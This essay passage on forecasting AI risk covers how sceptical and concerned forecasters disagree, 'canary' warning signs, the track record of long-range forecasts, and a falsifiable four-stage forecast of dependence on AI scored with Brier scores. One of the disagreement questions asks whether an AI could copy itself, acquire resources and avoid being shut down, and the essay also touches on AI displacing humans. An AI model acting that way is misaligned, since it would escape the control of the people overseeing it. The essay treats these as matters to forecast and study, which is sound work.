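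| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups hardly converged, although each could summarise the other's case well. The concerned participants' estimates moved little overall. Six of them lowered their estimates, but three of the six cited the growing response from governments and the public, which had little to do with the debate.

Participants and researchers collected about 250 ideas for events by 2030 that might change minds, and the researchers turned 33 of them into questions. The groups mostly found different ones informative:

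- For the sceptics, informative questions included whether superforecasters would change their views on AI risk, whether people would expect the development of technologies capable of killing everyone, and whether AI would heavily influence a democratic election.
- For the concerned group, they included whether respected alignment researchers would change their views, whether major powers would go to war, and whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

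Asking whether one's peers will change their minds only postpones the problem, because the peers also need a sign to base their judgment on. The question is still reasonable, since they might know something new.

The METR question did the most to bring the groups together, but only slightly. The researchers paired each sceptic with each concerned participant and ranked the pairs by how much the answer would reduce their disagreement. For the middle pair, the expected gap fell from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The researchers didn't ask how people would react to several surprises at once, which might explain more of the disagreement.

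Part of the reason is arithmetic. A sceptic who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can expect at most a 10% chance that her estimate will ever reach 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Some people also expect to learn nothing from a particular question. In the study's data, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, one participant's estimate stays at 3% whichever way a question turns out.

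People may also imagine different events when they read the same question. If it asks about an AI that resists being shut down, a worried participant might picture one that defies a powerful government, while a sceptic might picture a harmless case that only technically counts. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong raised a similar doubt about the METR question. Its criteria could mean either that surviving copies of an AI need only restart the ones that had been switched off, or that the AI must break into secured computer clusters. Unless the criteria rule out one reading, two graders could reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

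Most of these questions will not be resolved until 2030, and the institute does not appear to have published a result for any of them by October 2026. The easiest to follow is whether US economic growth will average more than 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. The answer will probably be no, because growth has so far been ordinary. If it averages 2.5% over the first four years, it will have to exceed 5.5% over the last four. But both groups had judged this question uninformative, along with whether AI would write academic articles and popular apps by itself, so a "no" should barely change how much they disagree.

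The last row of the table may offer a better test, because it concerns control over the future, which is close to the disempowerment thesis, and the median answers are 405 years apart. Someone who expects AI to displace humans by 2045 should expect much of the change to be under way by 2035, for instance in institutions that can no longer overrule their AI systems, while someone who expects it in 2450 has no reason to expect this. The participants agreed far more about the next thousand years than about this century, which suggests that they disagree mostly about speed.

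### Mapping causes to find warning signs

A conditional tree needs no causes. An event can be informative just because it tends to occur in the same futures as the outcome. In Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, the signs are instead developments that make later ones possible. The name comes from the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. The method has three steps:

1. Experts from several disciplines list milestones on the way to some major change. Machine-learning researchers, for example, describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and each limit becomes a milestone to be overcome.
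2. The experts draw a map with arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B.
3. They look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks that block the only route to something important. These are the canaries.

Suppose experts applied this method to the hospital that uses AI to read chest scans, and drew arrows from "hospitals stop training radiologists" to three later events: nobody can take over during an outage, nobody can judge whether the software ranks patients sensibly, and the hospital can't threaten to leave its supplier. The number of training places would then be a canary, and health ministries often have that figure long before any of the three events happens. A causal map also shows where to intervene, which a sign that merely accompanies dependence would not.

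Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate the method with the manipulation of voters. They assume that clumsy language is what holds back automated accounts on social media, since people leave a conversation when they notice they are talking to a bot. Progress in language processing would then be the warning sign. Language models have since become far more fluent, yet AI propaganda has not been as effective as one *AI 2027* author had feared. This shows how a warning sign can fail, since removing one obstacle may change little if there are several. It doesn't refute the method, because no panel of experts had drawn the map for this example.

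Cremer and Whittlestone's other example is AI that matches an average adult at the mental skills that jobs require. It is based on interviews with 25 experts, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows in the diagram themselves. One canary, or early warning sign, they suggest is flexible memory, which they think would allow AI to keep learning and to revise old conclusions when it gets new information.

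The method gives no probabilities, so a forecaster at 20% can't tell from a canary alone whether to move to 43% or to 21%. It also gives no estimate of how much time remains, and one breakthrough could be followed by others too quickly for anyone to prepare. Cremer and Whittlestone would rather watch some signs that turn out to be false alarms than miss a real one. That is sensible for a government deciding what to monitor, but it makes the signs less useful for testing a theory, because a sign that often appears when the theory is false is weak evidence for it. Cremer and Whittlestone call their proposal a prototype and say that only trials can show how accurate it is.

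### How long-range forecasts have fared

All these methods rely on people's judgement about events decades away, and there is little evidence on how good that judgement is. The best evidence comes from a 2023 paper by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, which checked forecasts of slow-moving political variables made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Rosenberg and colleagues add that on some types of question, experts beat simple extrapolation from base rates even over 25 years, although their forecasts were much less accurate than those for two years or less.

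This result is more encouraging than Tetlock's earlier finding that experts barely beat chance, but it covers changes that rarely happen. Anyone who predicts that a given border won't move will nearly always be right, so experts can improve on that prediction only by identifying the few borders that will. Reliance on AI is changing much faster than borders do, and nobody has 25 years of forecasts about it to check.

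The 2022 tournament allows a different check because it asked about both the near future and 2100. The institute later reviewed 38 short-term questions whose answers had become known. Forecasters who had been accurate on them did not lean towards one view of long-term risk, so accuracy about the early 2020s was no reason to trust a person's estimate for 2100, whether high or low.

The superforecasters had underestimated AI even more than the experts had. They expected an AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached a gold-medal score in 2025. The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an undated secondary source, reports that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to AI test results that were later achieved. But an early event strongly favours one side only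 if that side had thought it much more likely. If a worried forecaster gives an event a 12% chance and a sceptic gives it 10%, the event multiplies the odds that the worried forecaster is right by only 1.2. People can also agree about how capable AI will become and still disagree about whether it will kill anyone, as the two groups in the 2023 project did.

Back-testing, or trying a forecasting method on the past, could provide more evidence without waiting until 2050. David Duvenaud and his colleagues are training language models only on old texts, which would allow this. Researchers could ask a model whose texts end in 1950 for the probabilities of several hundred events by 1975, and compare its Brier score with that of a simple extrapolation. They could also check whether the signs that the model rated as informative preceded the outcomes. Duvenaud reported no results on the models' accuracy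 when he described the project to 80,000 Hours in August 2025, and no test published since then appears to have shown that they can forecast decades ahead.

Good results would need careful interpretation, because later information can get into old texts and the researchers who write the questions already know what happened. They might ask a 1950 model whether people will walk on the Moon by 1975, choosing that project from thousands of ambitious ones because it succeeded. A fairer test would take its questions from predictions and worries that people published at the time, including the many that never came true.

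## A four-stage forecast written so that it can fail

The following example forecast covers the United States until 31 December 2030. Its four stages are wide use of AI, routine delegation to AI, loss of the ability to do tasks without AI, and AI becoming too costly to remove. The thresholds and probabilities are illustrative, and the forecast is not meant as an actual prediction.

| Stage | Indicator | Threshold | Data source | Refuting result |
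|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide use | Share of firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 50%, averaged over the last six surveys of 2030 | Census Bureau's survey of employers | Average below 50% |
| Routine delegation | Share of employed adults who say AI now does all or nearly all of a task their team used to give to a coworker or contractor | 40% in July 2030 | Yearly repeat of a 2026 poll | Below 40% |
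| Lost ability | Score on fixed tasks that staff do without AI | At least half of delegating organisations score 10% or more below their 2027 baseline, and at most a quarter of other organisations do | Yearly drills, not yet begun | Fewer than half show the loss, or more than a quarter of the others do too |
| Costly removal | Extra spending needed to keep service, including waiting times, at its 2027 level during a month without AI | More than 10% of normal spending in at least half of delegating organisations | Month-long drills, not yet begun | Fewer than half need to spend that much |

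### Wide use and delegation: data that already exist

The Census Bureau's figure for wide use rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, or about eight percentage points a year. At that pace it would reach about 60% by the end of 2030, but the forecast allows for growth to slow to six points a year. The average over six surveys covers the whole sample and is steadier than a single reading, which can jump, especially in one industry. Kent Applied shows AI use among health care and social assistance businesses rising from 24.8% to 27.6% in two weeks.

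There is one measurement of delegation. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) describes a July 2026 poll of 1,106 employed adults about ten work tasks. In the poll, 20% said that, for at least one of the tasks, AI now did all or nearly all of what they or their team had previously given to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis was the most common of these tasks, at 7.1%. Ipsos (2026), which conducted the poll, reports a margin of error of three points, so a result of 41% in 2030 could mean that the true share was 38%.

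The question is also an imperfect measure of delegation because it leaves out tasks that workers used to do themselves and doesn't cover whether anybody checks the result. In the same poll, workers used only 6% of AI outputs unchanged. A Census question about work that takes effect before an employee checks it would be better, but it would have no baseline until the Bureau started asking it. In the meantime, Epoch AI or another organisation would have to repeat the poll every July with the same wording.

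### Lost ability and costly removal: drills that would have to begin

No national data exist for the last two stages, although some survey results could be mistaken for such data. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports workers' estimates of how many more hours their work would have taken without AI. Of these workers, 31% said one to two hours and 15% said more than four. These are estimates of how much AI helps, not of how much ability workers have lost.

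A withdrawal test for organisations could begin in 2027. An independent institute would recruit 1,000 organisations that don't yet let AI finish tasks unchecked. Once a year, their staff would spend two days on a fixed set of realistic tasks without AI. By 2030 some would have started delegating, and the rest would serve as a comparison group. If 400 had started, the share of them with a loss would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The Census Bureau's survey couldn't track the same organisations each year because, the Bureau explains, it replaces its entire sample annually and then leaves those businesses out for at least another year.

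Waiting would make the drills harder to run. In a study by METR (2026), 57 programmers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One programmer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. More programmers than before also declined to take part, partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR suggests using fixed tasks or running shorter, better-paid experiments. The drills would use fixed tasks, and employers would include all the relevant staff, so individuals could not choose what to attempt.

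Organisations could still drop out. Suppose 60 of the 400 leave, and 190 of the remaining 340 show a loss. The share of all 400 with a loss is then between 47.5% (190/400), if none of the leavers lost ability, and 62.5% (250/400), if all of them did. A cautious rule would count the stage as reached only if the lower figure were at least 50%. That rule favours sceptics, because organisations that struggle without AI may be the most likely to leave, so the institute should publish both figures.

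Hospitals already prepare for losing electronic patient records. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025), a guide from the federal office for health information technology, recommends training and testing staff on working without them, keeping paper forms ready, and reviewing any unexpected failure that lasts more than 24 hours. But hospitals use the guide to rate how much of its advice they have followed, not to measure how well staff treat patients during a failure. Exercises about AI have a similar limit. Holland & Knight's *AI Interrupted* (2026) announced a three-hour online exercise in which participants from several sectors would work through a disruptive AI scenario and identify what their organisations depended on. This can reveal a forgotten dependency, but participants don't have to do their work without AI.

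The last stage needs a longer test, since staff can postpone difficult work for two days but not for a month. One department in each organisation would go without AI for a month and could hire temporary workers, while the institute recorded the extra cost. Surveys are easier to run, but they collect opinions about the cost instead of measuring it. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) summarises a US Chamber of Commerce survey in which 78% of small businesses using AI said that limiting access would slow their growth. The Chamber lobbies for business, and slower growth alone would not show that these businesses depend on AI.

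Some of the most important cases may be too dangerous to test this way. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a forum post, warns that a petrochemical plant could keep its formal procedures for manual control but lose the ability to run safely for 24 to 72 hours without AI. The institute would have to test such a plant's staff on a simulator. If it left these plants out, it would probably underestimate how disruptive removing AI would be.

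### The chain rule

A stage counts as reached only if the one before it has been reached as well. The forecaster therefore gives each stage a probability that assumes the previous one, and multiplies:

P(stage) = P(previous stage) × P(stage, given previous stage)

| Stage | Probability given the previous stage | Calculation | Probability of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide use | – | – | 60% |
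| Routine delegation | 67% | 0.60 × 0.67 | 40% |
| Lost ability | 63% | 0.40 × 0.63 | 25% |
| Costly removal | 40% | 0.25 × 0.40 | 10% |

A later stage cannot be more likely than an earlier one, because every future that includes costly removal also includes the other three stages. A forecaster contradicts herself if she gives costly removal a 30% chance because she finds a story about it convincing, but gives lost ability only 25%. The table also implies a 40% chance that society reaches none of the stages, which is the most likely single outcome.

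The counting rule makes the arithmetic exact, but it also makes the order true by definition. To test the order, graders must record when each indicator crosses its own threshold, regardless of the others. Removing AI could easily become costly before staff lose the ability to work without it. A hospital's radiologists, for example, might keep their skills but receive more scans than they can read unaided. If half of the organisations were in that position and their staff still scored well in the drills, the forecast would have the order wrong.

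### Scoring the five possible results

Suppose that only the first two stages occur. The Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, is:

[(0.60 − 1)² + (0.40 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² + (0.10 − 0)²] / 4 = 0.148

This is about 0.15, compared with 0.25 for someone who answered 50% every time. That baseline is easy to beat, so a better comparison would be a forecaster who agrees about use and delegation but thinks people will keep their skills, and who gives the four stages 60%, 40%, 5% and 1%.

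| Stages reached | Staged forecast | Rival forecast | Constant 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Wide use only | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| First two | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| First three | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| All four | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The staged forecaster scores the same whether both of the first two stages occur or neither does. She also outscores a constant forecast of 50% in every case where people keep their abilities, although her theory says that delegation tends to erode them. Her rival scores slightly better than she does in those cases and much worse if people lose them. Which of the two scores better therefore depends almost entirely on the drills.

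### Why four linked stages are weak evidence

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a formula for how much two forecasters' Brier scores can differ by luck. If their probabilities typically differ by *δ* over *N* independent questions, the gap due to chance has a standard deviation of at most *δ*/√*N*. With 100 questions and a typical difference of 0.1, this limit is 0.01, so a gap of more than 0.02 is unlikely to be luck.

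Over the four stages, the staged forecast typically differs from a constant 50% by about 0.25. The limit is therefore 0.25/√4, or about 0.12, and the gap would have to exceed about 0.25 to be convincing. The actual gap of 0.10 could easily be luck. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but one failure early in the chain decides all the later stages. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends large sets of questions with outcomes as uncorrelated as possible, so that forecasters don't get credit for one lucky guess several times.

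Repeating the forecast in several sectors or countries would give more outcomes, but fewer independent ones than it seems. If every pair of *N* sectors has a correlation of *ρ*, together they provide about as much evidence as this many independent sectors:

Effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

Ten sectors provide only as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones if their correlation is 0.5, or 5.3 if it is 0.1. Sectors that buy the same AI models in the same economy probably have a correlation closer to 0.5. *ForecastBench* (2024), which compares AI systems' forecasts, acknowledges that its statistical tests treat questions as independent and may therefore overstate confidence in the differences between systems.

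Comparing sectors avoids part of this problem, because a recession or a new AI model would affect both sectors being compared. Researchers could match each of eight sectors that delegate heavily to AI with a similar one that delegates little. The staged theory predicts that the heavily delegating sector will lose more ability in most pairs. If delegation made no difference and the pairs were independent, that sector would lose more in at least seven of the eight pairs only 3.5% of the time. The drills would need many more organisations, since dividing 1,000 among 16 sectors leaves only about 60 in each.

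Countries differ more in their laws and labour markets, so comparing them is useful too if researchers ask the same questions everywhere. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. The Census Bureau's figure for American firms was about 18% at the time. If researchers used the Census survey for the United States and the executive survey for the other countries, the other countries would seem to be years ahead.

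### Rules for running the test

The forecast should include the exact wording of every question, along with any examples. When the Census Bureau replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in October 2026, it also changed the examples. In the two versions Willison reproduces, the old examples were technologies such as machine learning and voice recognition, and the new ones are uses such as pricing, marketing and customer service. Changing the examples could by itself change how many firms answer yes. The legal definition could change too. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the order behind the new name also required a proposed federal definition within 60 days. The forecaster should therefore write her own definition of AI into the criteria and keep it until 2030.

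She and her rival should also name judges before the first drill. Each could choose one, and those two could choose a third. The judges would apply the published figures even when a result fell within the margin of error, and would explain their decision in writing.

Surveys can stop or change, so the criteria need a plan for both cases. The Census Bureau collected no data for three two-week periods because of the 2025 government shutdown. If that happens again, the judges could use the six most recent surveys completed before the deadline. If the Bureau changes the question substantially, they could convert the new figures only if it had asked each version to a random half of the same sample. Otherwise they would switch to a backup series with its own threshold, fixed now. For example, Allen reports that 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025, and the backup threshold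 could be 70%. The original 50% would be too low, because the executive survey already meets it. If the backup series had also ended, the judges would leave that stage unscored.

The rival should publish her probabilities on the same day as the staged forecaster. Both may revise their forecasts later, but the judges score the originals and report the revisions separately.

A threshold counts only if it is reached by 31 December 2030, although the judges may wait until June 2031 for the data. If 49% of firms use AI at the deadline and 51% three months later, wide use is a miss. Under the counting rule, the other three stages are then misses too, which is another reason to publish every indicator separately. The deadline also applies to the claim that delegation causes lost ability. If at least 100 organisations in the drills have delegated for two years by then and have lost no more ability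 than the others, the judges record the claim as wrong rather than late. A forecaster who thinks skills take longer to fade can publish a separate forecast for 2035, but only before the first drill.
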